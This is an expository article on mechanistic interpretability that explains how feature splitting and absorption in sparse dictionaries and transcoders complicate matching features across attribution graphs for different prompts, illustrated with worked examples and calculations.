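# Feature splitting and absorption as confounds when matching features across prompts

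## Attribution graphs and the search for one circuit behind many prompts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of neural networks compute their outputs. For a language model, researchers often start from a single prompt and draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the learned units that were active while the model processed the prompt. These units are called features, and arrows show how each one affected the others and the answer. Such a graph explains one answer, so to explain an ability, such as recalling capitals or adding numbers, researchers have to combine the graphs of many prompts. To do that, they must decide when features in different graphs do the same job. Two side effects of training the features make this harder. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace one general feature. In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over a general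 feature's contribution, and the general feature doesn't activate where it should.

In a much-studied example, a capable model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised a direct link between the two cities from similar sentences in its training data. The answer is "Austin" either way, so you can't tell from the output alone which route the model took. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and found that it used both routes at once.

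### Features in place of neurons

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it in turn. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use neurons to process each position separately.

Models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which is called superposition. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons poor units for a diagram. For example, a list of the neurons active on "Dallas" is hard to interpret.

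The usual remedy is a sparse dictionary, a second network that re-expresses a vector from inside the model as a combination of a few features out of a very large set. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for drawing attribution graphs, write it as

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

Here $h$ is the input vector, $\tilde{h}'$ is the dictionary's approximation of some target vector, and $f$ is a function with nonnegative outputs. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. There are often at least 32 times as many features as entries in $h$, but nearly all of them are zero on any given token. Feature $i$ consists of row $i$ of the encoder $W_{enc}$, which determines when the feature fires, and column $i$ of the decoder $W_{dec}$, which the feature adds to the output, scaled by its activation.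 Both stay the same across prompts.

A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary that approximates its own input vector, so it describes what the model represents at one point in the network. A transcoder is a dictionary that takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Because it stands in for the layer's computation, researchers can trace effects through it without dealing with the layer's neurons.

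The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) goes a step further: each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper behind the Claude study, compute the activations at layer $\ell$ from the residual stream $x^\ell$ as

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),$$

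where JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it lies above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ sums what all features up to that layer write there:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimises the sum of two terms, a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 \; + \; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

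The first term is small when the features together reproduce the real MLP outputs $y^\ell$, and the second is small when few features are active. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds roughly $\lambda$ to the loss however strong it is, so the penalty is close to a fixed amount per active feature. Neither term depends on whether a feature matches a concept at the level of generality a person would choose.

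Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest of these dictionaries averaged 88 and 235 active features per token, respectively. When the team replaced all the research model's MLP layers with the features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. A graph of the real model's behaviour therefore needs to account for what the dictionary misses.

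### Building the graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues close the gap by correcting the substitute model separately for each prompt. They run the real model on the prompt, record which features fire, and add an error node wherever the features' combined output doesn't match the true MLP output. They also freeze that run's attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on each earlier one, and its normalisation denominators. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the real model's output on that prompt.

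Freezing has a second benefit. With attention and normalisation fixed, and transcoder features bridging the MLP layers, the input to any feature is a linear function of the features before it. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then simply

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

the activation of the source times a linear weight. To get the weight, one adds up every linear path, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads, that leads from the source's decoder to the target's encoder. The edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation, the value to which JumpReLU applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has activation 6 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. The edge is 3. If all other edges into the "Texas" feature sum to 1, its pre-activation is 4, and it fires provided its threshold is lower than that.

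The nodes of the finished graph are active features, input tokens, error terms and possible output tokens. Each feature node is a feature at one token position, so a feature that fires on three tokens makes three nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the output can't be traced back past them. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended from the end of the sentence back to "Dallas", because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

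Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, then $A^2$ holds the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ of all three-step paths, and the sum

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

measures the influence of each node on every other by all routes. They rank the nodes by influence on the output, keep the top ones until these account for about 80% of the total, and thin out the remaining edges in a similar way at about 98%.

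Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, but loses roughly 20% of the behaviour explained. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The node count depends heavily on the threshold. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the graph has 236 nodes when the threshold is 95% of influence, 55 at the default of 80%, and 27 at 70%. As the threshold drops from 95% to 70%, the completeness score, which measures how much of the important input to the nodes comes from features that remain in the graph, falls from 0.87 to 0.58.

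Groups prune attribution graphs differently. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) first keeps the 4,096 most influential feature nodes, then applies thresholds of 80% for nodes and 95% for edges, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) allows 7,500 feature nodes before any pruning. Ameisen and colleagues call their own thresholds arbitrary. If a feature appears in one pruned graph but not in another, it may well have been active on both prompts and fallen just below the cut in the second.

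### The Dallas graph

A pruned graph is still too detailed to read at a glance, so researchers group nodes that play a similar role on the prompt into supernodes and treat each group as one unit. They have mostly done this by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that a full annotation can take one to two hours per graph, and uses a language model to do the grouping instead. The paper's graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 42 features after heavy pruning. Its less heavily pruned graphs, for other prompts, have around 585.

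In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, and the word "capital" excites features that promote naming a capital ("say a capital"). The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together excite "say Austin" features and also raise the probability of "Austin" directly. A set of direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" forms a weaker shortcut to the answer. The group labels leave out a lot of detail. For instance, one feature in the "Texas" group fires on text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with its role in this sentence.

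The graph describes a substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model by steering, which means changing feature activations during a run. When they pushed the "Dallas" group's activations below zero, the "Texas" group weakened, the "say a capital" group barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

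Their most informative test used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas. Its graph had the same layout, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". The team then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the "California" features from the Oakland graph, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features from one prompt had worked in the middle of another prompt's computation, which is hard to explain unless the later steps are at least partly shared.

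Other models show a similar pattern. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points to very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, which earlier work had traced with neurons as the units. Patel and colleagues built 100 questions of this type for Gemma-2-2B, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. Their pipeline found a supernode for the middle step in 97, and human review found suitable features in two of the other three. However, the graphs agree only in their labels, which reflect a human or machine judgment that a group of features stood for the state or country in question. The result does not establish that any individual feature recurred.

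### From one prompt to many

In a 2025 review of circuit research on the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one particular input. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y. Similarly, it can show the steps from Dallas to Austin without showing how the model stores facts in general. The review lists merging graphs from several prompts as future work.

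Researchers are looking for an input-general circuit, a description of a mechanism that holds across a whole class of prompts. For capitals, the mechanism might be that features for a city excite features for its state, and these, together with "say a capital", excite features for that state's capital. Some parts of the description change with the prompt, such as "Texas" becoming "California", but "say a capital" should appear for every state, and "Texas" should appear for Houston as well as for Dallas. Researchers could use such a circuit to make predictions about cities nobody has traced yet, which they cannot do with a single graph. They could also separate prompts on which the model takes both steps from prompts on which it relies on the shortcut alone.

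Ameisen and colleagues name the ideal themselves: interpretable units that mean the same thing everywhere, joined by interpretable edges that are "globally valid". Their own graphs, they write, are only locally valid. On the side of the edges the reason is plain. An edge scales with the activation of its source, and part of its weight runs through attention patterns that change with every prompt, so the same two features can have a strong connection in one graph and a faint one in the next. (The team also computed global weights, which do not depend on the prompt, but found most of them difficult to interpret.)

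The nodes seem to be a more reliable basis for comparing graphs. Every graph of a given model uses the same dictionary, and feature number $i$ has the same encoder and decoder on all prompts. It therefore seems natural to match nodes by index, treating two nodes as the same only if they are the same numbered feature.

Researchers already compare features across prompts. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, present a tool that pools each feature's score over rephrasings of the same fact, but they have not yet evaluated it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports how often particular features recur in the graphs of 100 prompts for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. The features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, while the rest of each graph varied. The paper interprets this as many circuits around one shared core. The recurrence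 is evidence that feature numbers carry over between prompts. The variation is harder to interpret, because counting features by number gives the same result whether the model did something different on each prompt or did the same thing through differently numbered features. Friedman and Song note that a single feature rarely changes the answer much, since a concept is split across several features.

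Lindsey and colleagues take features that recur across prompts as a sign that a mechanism generalises. They treat the amount of generalisation they find as only a lower bound, again because two distinct features might contribute to the same mechanism. Matching by index rules out that possibility, because it assumes that a feature number marks the same step on every prompt and that the same number marks that step whenever the model repeats it.

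## Why training for sparsity splits and absorbs features

Whether a feature index marks the same step on every prompt depends on how the dictionary was trained. Splitting one concept among three features raises neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty, as long as only one of the three fires at a time. Under some common conditions, it lowers the loss.

### How a concept splits

Suppose that a model marks every word that starts with L by adding a vector $g$, and also adds $c_1$ if the L is a capital or $c_2$ if it is lowercase. Let $g$ have length 1 and the other two length 0.5, with all three at right angles and both cases equally common. (The numbers are invented.) A dictionary could handle these words in three ways:

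| Dictionary | Fires on "Lake" | Fires on "lake" | Squared error | Active features per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general feature | L | L | 0.125 | 1 |
| Two split features | capital L | lowercase l | 0 | 1 |
| General feature plus two for case | L, capital | L, lowercase | 0 | 2 |

The single feature can at best write the average of the two vectors, so it is slightly wrong on every word. The split pair removes this error without activating more features. A person would probably choose the last arrangement, which is the only one where the same feature fires on both words without any error, but it activates twice as many features. A small dictionary may only have room for the general feature because its other features are needed elsewhere. When there are features to spare, the split pair has the lowest loss.

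In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found such a pair in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l and feature 7657 on tokens that start with a capital L. To detect splits, the team trained a classifier on the best single feature for a letter, then added features one at a time and tracked the classifier's F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. For L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08. For N, no added feature raised it by even 0.01, so the classifier needed only one feature. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

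Anthropic researchers first described splitting in 2023, in a model with a single layer. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one feature for base64, a format that writes binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three base64 features. One fired mostly on the letters, one mostly on the digits, and one on strings that encoded ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more. The researchers conjectured that these narrower features were closer to the ones the model itself uses, and that a small dictionary summarises them.

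That conjecture may hold for base64, but splitting on its own is weak evidence for it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. For a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two, so splitting lowered the loss even though there was no finer structure to find. Makelov and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on the task of predicting which of two names comes next. A variable with two possible values was spread over at least ten features, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no apparent meaning. If you matched features by index, you would count ten or more variants of that one variable. Shi and colleagues looked for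 a study showing that these features had distinct roles and found none.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, points out that a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per input and explain nothing. No feature would recur on a different input. A smaller dictionary reduces this problem but can introduce another. When there are fewer features than concepts, training can merge concepts that tend to occur together into one feature, which researchers call hedging.

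### Features along a curve

Capital and lowercase are two separate contexts, so two features cover them. When a model tracks something that varies continuously, it's less obvious how many features there should be. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires the model to track the number of characters since the last line break.

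The team found ten crosscoder features whose activity rises and falls with this count. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that covers several layers at once. Each feature fires over a limited range, and later features in the series cover wider ranges. The ranges overlap, so two or three features are active at a time. In one attribution graph, the last word activated a feature that fires from about 35 to 55 characters and another that fires from about 45 to 65.

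The model appears to represent the count as a position on a curve, or manifold. The average activity for each count from 1 to 150 traces a twisting curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions. Together the features cover this curve, with each covering one stretch. Replacing the position on the curve with that of a different count was enough to change whether the model inserted a line break.

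A prompt that ends 40 characters into a line activates different character-count features from one that ends 100 characters in, but the computation that uses the count is largely the same. Gurnee and colleagues traced this computation to attention heads that line up the count with the width of earlier lines and respond when the two are close. A single head does this for lines of any width, and several such heads work together to make the estimate more precise. This is the clearest case so far of one mechanism behind many features, because the researchers could describe the mechanism without using the features. They call the extra parts in the feature description a "complexity tax".

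If tiling lowers the loss, a larger dictionary might keep dividing the curve into shorter stretches. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) tested this on a toy circle with dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 features. More features, each firing on a shorter arc, reduced the total loss slightly, and the paper warns that a dictionary might do this at the expense of learning rarer features. The stretches didn't seem to keep getting shorter in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where dictionaries of different sizes had count features with very similar ranges, so the tiling may be less arbitrary than the toy model suggests.

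Ordinary splitting also occurred alongside the tiling. Three features all covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one fired at any line width, another mainly in text with long lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line. So two prompts with the same character count can activate different features. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, also found features with hill-shaped responses to position, and reports that automatically generated labels often miss their role in counting. Comparing features by label instead of by number therefore won't reliably match such features.

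### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

Absorption, unlike splitting, requires a parent concept and a child concept whose presence implies the parent. In the standard example, the parent is "starts with S" and the child is the word "short".

Take the two inputs "Sam" and "short". Both start with S, and one of them is also the word "short". If the dictionary has one feature for each concept, "Sam" activates the first and "short" activates both, which makes three activations. Now change the "short" feature so that its decoder writes the "starts with S" direction as well as its own, and change the encoder of the "starts with S" feature so that it stays off on "short":

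| Input | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Sam" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" (writes both directions) |
| Total activations | 3 | 2 |

The reconstruction is perfect in both columns, because the "starts with S" direction is still there on "short" but comes from a different feature. The second column has fewer activations, so its loss is lower.

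A dictionary doesn't have to jump from one column to the other. Chanin and colleagues show that there is a smooth path between them along which the loss falls all the way. Let $f_1$ be the parent's direction and $f_2$ the child's, both of length 1 and at right angles. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and set the two encoders and decoders to

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2,\qquad e_2 = f_2,\qquad d_1 = f_1,\qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

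A feature's activation is the product of its encoder with the input, or zero if that is negative. On "Sam" the input is $f_1$. The parent feature has activation 1, the child feature 0, and the output is $f_1$, as it should be. On "short" the input is $f_1 + f_2$. The parent feature now has activation $1-\delta$ and the child feature 1, so the output is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

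The terms in $\delta$ cancel, so the reconstruction is exact at every point on the path. The sparsity cost, which here is the average sum of the activations, does change. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that parent and child occur together and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone, the cost is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

The sparsity penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, as long as the child sometimes occurs. For example, if the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the penalty drops from 0.30 to 0.25. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss, so the penalty pushes it towards absorption at every point.

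This works even when the loss penalizes the child's longer decoder. The loss for cross-layer transcoders does so by multiplying each activation by the length of the feature's decoder. In a simple version, the penalty on "short" is $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls throughout, from 2 at $\delta=0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta=1$. It also falls if you apply the tanh from the transcoder loss to each term. The cancellation carries over to transcoders if the parent's and the child's contributions to the layer's output add.

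Shi and colleagues note that the argument covers only one family of solutions under idealised conditions, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. Chanin and colleagues therefore also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each one perfectly. When one direction (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the autoencoder absorbed the parent into the child and left the two independent directions untouched.

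Variations on this experiment gave partial absorption, in which the parent feature still fires on the child's inputs, but weakly, when the parent's strength varied. The child feature then can't contribute exactly the right amount of the parent's direction, so the parent feature adds the rest. With both concepts present at strength 1, the parent feature had an activation of 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred alone. When the parent's strength was 0.75, its feature didn't fire. The hierarchy needn't be strict, since a milder form appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

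Some dictionaries keep only a fixed number of the most active features instead of using a sparsity penalty. Absorption appeared in these dictionaries too. If one feature can represent what would otherwise take two, the dictionary can use the spare activation to reduce the error elsewhere.

### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in a real language model, researchers need a concept for which they know when a feature should fire. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word for the model to complete. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the first letter from the model's internal activity at the new word's position. The features in every Gemma Scope dictionary did worse than the probe at identifying the letter.

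A dictionary for layer 3 has 16,000 features, of which 59 are active on an average token. Its feature 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. However, it didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

The decoder of 1085 pointed only slightly in the probe's "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for 6510. But 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction. To find out whether the model used it, the team set each active feature to zero in turn and measured the score for the correct letter relative to the average score for the other letters. Removing 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, and no other feature changed it by as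 much as 0.5. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared, so the model was getting the S in "short" from 1085, a feature that anyone would label with the word itself.

This is strong evidence, but it covers only one feature in one dictionary, so the team defined an absorption rate to measure how common the effect was. They first identified the main features for a letter, including any splits, and collected the words on which none of these features activated but the probe was right. A word counted as absorption if the feature with the largest effect on the answer pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeded the second-largest by at least 1.0. The rate is the number of these words divided by the number of words the probe got right.

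Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including smaller sets they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Average rates across letters reached about 0.35 and were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries, though rates varied widely between letters. They consider these rates underestimates because their definition excludes parent features that still fire weakly and cases where several features share the absorbed direction. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has estimated how often the measure counts something else as absorption.

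### Measuring absorption across dictionaries

The original measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then attention has moved the letter to the end of the prompt, so removing features at the word itself has little effect. Karvonen and colleagues therefore replaced the removal test in their benchmark. They measure how much of the probe's direction each feature adds, and compute for each word

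$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{amount from other features}}{\text{amount from other features} + \text{amount from the main features}}.$$

The score is zero if the main features account for all of the direction in the model's activity. The benchmark averages the score over all words that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the main feature for S still fires weakly on some word and adds 2 units of the direction, while three other features add 7 between them. The new score is 7/9, or about 0.78. The original definition doesn't count this word because the main feature still fires. The benchmark's developers found that in some dictionaries, most cases involved a weak main feature, several absorbing features, or both.

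The new measure detects more absorption but is weaker evidence of it, since it doesn't test whether the model uses what the other features add. Its published thresholds are also as loose as possible, so any feature that happens to point slightly in the right direction adds to the score. It is therefore better suited to comparing dictionaries than to counting the words the main features miss. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an average fraction and also counts cases of full absorption, in which the main features are inactive and one other feature supplies at least 40% of the direction. It also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, which is useful because most of the evidence concerns spelling.

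By the benchmark's measure, absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, though only slightly for Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn several levels of detail at once. Absorption fell when more features were active per token.

Recent dictionaries still show absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists scores that correspond to absorption rates of 3% to 16%, with 5% for a baseline trained on 500 million tokens. These dictionaries have roughly 270 to 400 active features per token, above the usual range of 20 to 200, so sparser ones would probably show more absorption. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) compared several designs with 60 to 120 active features and got the lowest rates of both splitting and absorption by adding a penalty that encourages consistency across samples. The comparison set Matryoshka dictionaries aside because they reconstruct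 less accurately. All of these measurements are on sparse autoencoders. The loss gives transcoders the same incentive, but the rates may differ in the dictionaries used for attribution graphs.

### Partial detectors and hidden holes

When someone matches graphs by index, splitting and absorption both produce a missing feature number, but they leave different clues. Splitting produces several partial detectors that together cover the concept, such as one that fires on "Lake" and another that fires on "lake". If the contexts differ in an obvious way, such as upper and lower case, a researcher can guess what the other parts should be and look for them. Chanin and colleagues don't regard this kind of splitting as a serious problem for interpretation. Splitting is harder to deal with when the contexts have no obvious meaning, as with the ten features in GPT-2 small.

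Absorption leaves a feature that looks like a general detector but doesn't fire on some words it should. The examples on which feature 6510 fires most strongly all start with S, so you can't tell from them that "short" is an exception. You can't predict the exceptions from the concept either, because they depend on which words happened to get their own features. In these cases the first letter still affects the answer, but through the decoder of a feature with an unrelated label. A graph for "Sam" could show a general letter feature leading to the answer, while a graph for "short" could show a feature for that particular word. A reader would naturally conclude that the model applies a rule to "Sam" and has memorised the spelling of "short".

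Treating 6510 and 1085 as the same feature wouldn't fix this, because 1085 probably also represents the meaning of "short" and whatever else the model associates with the word. On a prompt about height, it may matter for reasons unrelated to spelling. Absorption does leave a trace in the weights, where the parent's encoder has a negative component along the child's direction and the child's decoder has a positive one along the parent's. Chanin and colleagues suggest searching for this mismatch between encoders and decoders, but caution that it can have other causes.

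## How one mechanism comes to look like several when graphs are compared

The most direct evidence that feature numbers don't carry over reliably from one prompt to the next comes from a small experiment with the word "during". Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for features that were active on all of them. Their graphs contain many "say X" features, which push the model towards a particular word, and a true "say during" feature should have been active on all twelve prompts. Instead, each feature was active on only some of them, and the features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

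The team concludes that feature splitting makes it difficult to study how well mechanisms generalise across prompts, because different features from the same category may be active on different prompts. Each feature may still represent something interpretable, such as one kind of context in which "during" comes next, but it is narrower than what a researcher wants to follow. A smaller dictionary might have more general features, though it would capture less of what the model computes.

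Twelve prompts and one word are enough to show that these dictionaries had no fully general "say during" feature. They can't show how narrow the features were, since a feature that fired on eleven prompts fails the test just as one that fired on two does. A feature that fires in 90% of the contexts where "during" comes next has only a $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%, chance of firing on all of twelve randomly chosen prompts. The experiment also doesn't establish that one mechanism produced the twelve answers, since the model might reach the same answer in different ways.

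The effect of dictionary size is more informative because the model stayed the same while the dictionary grew. The amount of sharing a researcher sees must therefore depend partly on the dictionary. The larger dictionaries may have picked up real distinctions that the smaller ones missed, but the number of features the prompts share still varies with the dictionary, so it doesn't describe the model alone.

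Near-duplicate features also appear within a single prompt. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Later in the graph, the group that promotes an acronym starting with D contains six features, while the group for an A in second place contains one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard individual features as partial contributors to a component of the mechanism.

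### The matching rules in use

The simplest way to compare graphs is to take their intersection, the set of features that appear in every graph. The "during" experiment applied this rule to active features, but most studies use a less strict one.

One option is to keep any unit that recurs often enough. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extract a circuit $C_i$ for each of $n$ examples of a task and define the task's circuit $S_P$ as the units that appear in at least a share $P$ of them. They then measure how much of a typical example's circuit this covers:

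$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

They applied this to 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each example's circuit was the top 10% of units by attribution score. At $P = 50\%$, median reuse was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were single neurons. Sparse autoencoder features, which they tested only on Gemma-2-2B, were reused slightly more than neurons.

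Li and Subramani mention splitting and absorption as possible confounds for circuits made of features. But neurons don't come from a dictionary, so neither effect can explain why neurons recur so rarely. This is a good reason not to attribute all the variation between feature graphs to the dictionary.

A second option is the Jaccard overlap, the number of features two sets share divided by the number in either:

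$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* studies language models that keep notes about a user between conversations. This takes three operations: extracting facts (Write), deciding whether to add, change or delete a note (Manage), and answering from the notes (Read). The researchers drew 200 graphs per operation, took the top 20 features of each graph, and counted how often each feature recurred. They then measured the Jaccard overlap between the 30 most recurrent features of each operation. The overlap between Write and Read fell from 0.154 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model to 0.091 in the 14-billion-parameter one, and the overlap between Write and Manage fell from 0.071 to zero.

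These figures are less precise than they look. With two lists of 30, an overlap of 0.154 means eight shared features, 0.091 means five, and 0.071 means four. The study describes the last drop, from four to none, as complete separation of the two operations. It has other evidence that the operations differ, including ablations, but overlap alone can't show whether differently numbered features on the two lists serve the same function.

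The third option is to pool scores. Friedman and Song built their tool, Circuit-Diff, to find features whose role in a graph changes when someone edits a fact in the model. For several phrasings of the same fact, the tool adds up a feature's scores over all token positions in each prompt and divides the sum by that prompt's median. It discards features whose activation rises on some phrasings and falls on others. It then combines the scores $\Phi(p)$ from the $m$ prompts with a power mean,

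$$M_\rho = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m}\Phi(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 1/2$, a setting called "breadth", the mean favours features that recur across phrasings. With $\rho = 2$, called "peak", it favours features that score very highly on at least one phrasing. No feature has to pass a threshold, so the rule is gentler, but it still treats each feature number separately.

### A calculation: one algorithm, fifty features

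Suppose a model solves every prompt of some class with the same ten steps. The dictionary has split each step's feature into five variants, and exactly one variant fires on each prompt, chosen with equal probability and independently for each step and prompt. All the numbers that follow are calculations from these assumptions, not measurements.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses a similar set-up to model splitting formally ("SAE latent" is another name for a sparse autoencoder's feature). Each variant is active on a separate share of the original feature's inputs, and all the variants write in the same direction. Together they contribute exactly what the original feature did, so the underlying model's computation is unchanged.

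Two prompts that run the same algorithm use the same variant for a given step with probability $5 \times (1/5)^2 = 0.2$. A three-step path matches only if all three variants agree, which has probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$, or one pair of prompts in 125. Two complete graphs have ten nodes each and share two on average. A pair that shares two has 18 different nodes in total, so its Jaccard overlap is $2/18$, or about 0.11. About one pair in nine shares no nodes.

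The same reasoning works for any number of variants $k$. In the last two rows, $s$ is the score of a variant on the prompts where it is active:

| | Formula | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sharing a step's node | $1/k$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chance of sharing a three-step path | $1/k^3$ | 1 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Jaccard overlap of typical graphs | $1/(2k-1)$ | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
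| Pooled score, $\rho=1/2$ | $s/k^2$ | $s$ | $0.25s$ | $0.04s$ | $0.01s$ |
| Pooled score, $\rho=2$ | $s/\sqrt{k}$ | $s$ | $0.71s$ | $0.45s$ | $0.32s$ |

Even a two-way split, such as one feature for capital letters and one for lowercase, reduces the overlap from 1 to a third.

Of the ways to compare graphs, intersection fails fastest as prompts are added. With five variants per step, the graphs from three prompts have an average of 0.4 nodes common to all three, and with twelve prompts there is almost certainly no node common to all twelve.

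A recurrence threshold does no better on a large sample. Each variant appears on about 20% of prompts, so none reaches 50%, the consensus circuit is empty, and Reuse@50% is zero. With only ten prompts, however, each variant has about a 3% chance of appearing on five or more, so one or two of the 50 variants will probably pass by luck. The circuit would then be nearly empty except for one or two "core" features, and a fresh set of ten prompts would probably give different ones.

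Pooling keeps every variant but lowers its score. A variant that scores $s$ on a fifth of the prompts and zero on the rest gets a pooled score of $0.2^{1/\rho}s$, which is $0.04s$ for breadth and about $0.45s$ for peak. An uninteresting feature might fire on every prompt, perhaps because it responds to the prompt's format, and score only $s/20$ each time. Its pooled score is still $0.05s$, so it ranks above all 50 variants on breadth.

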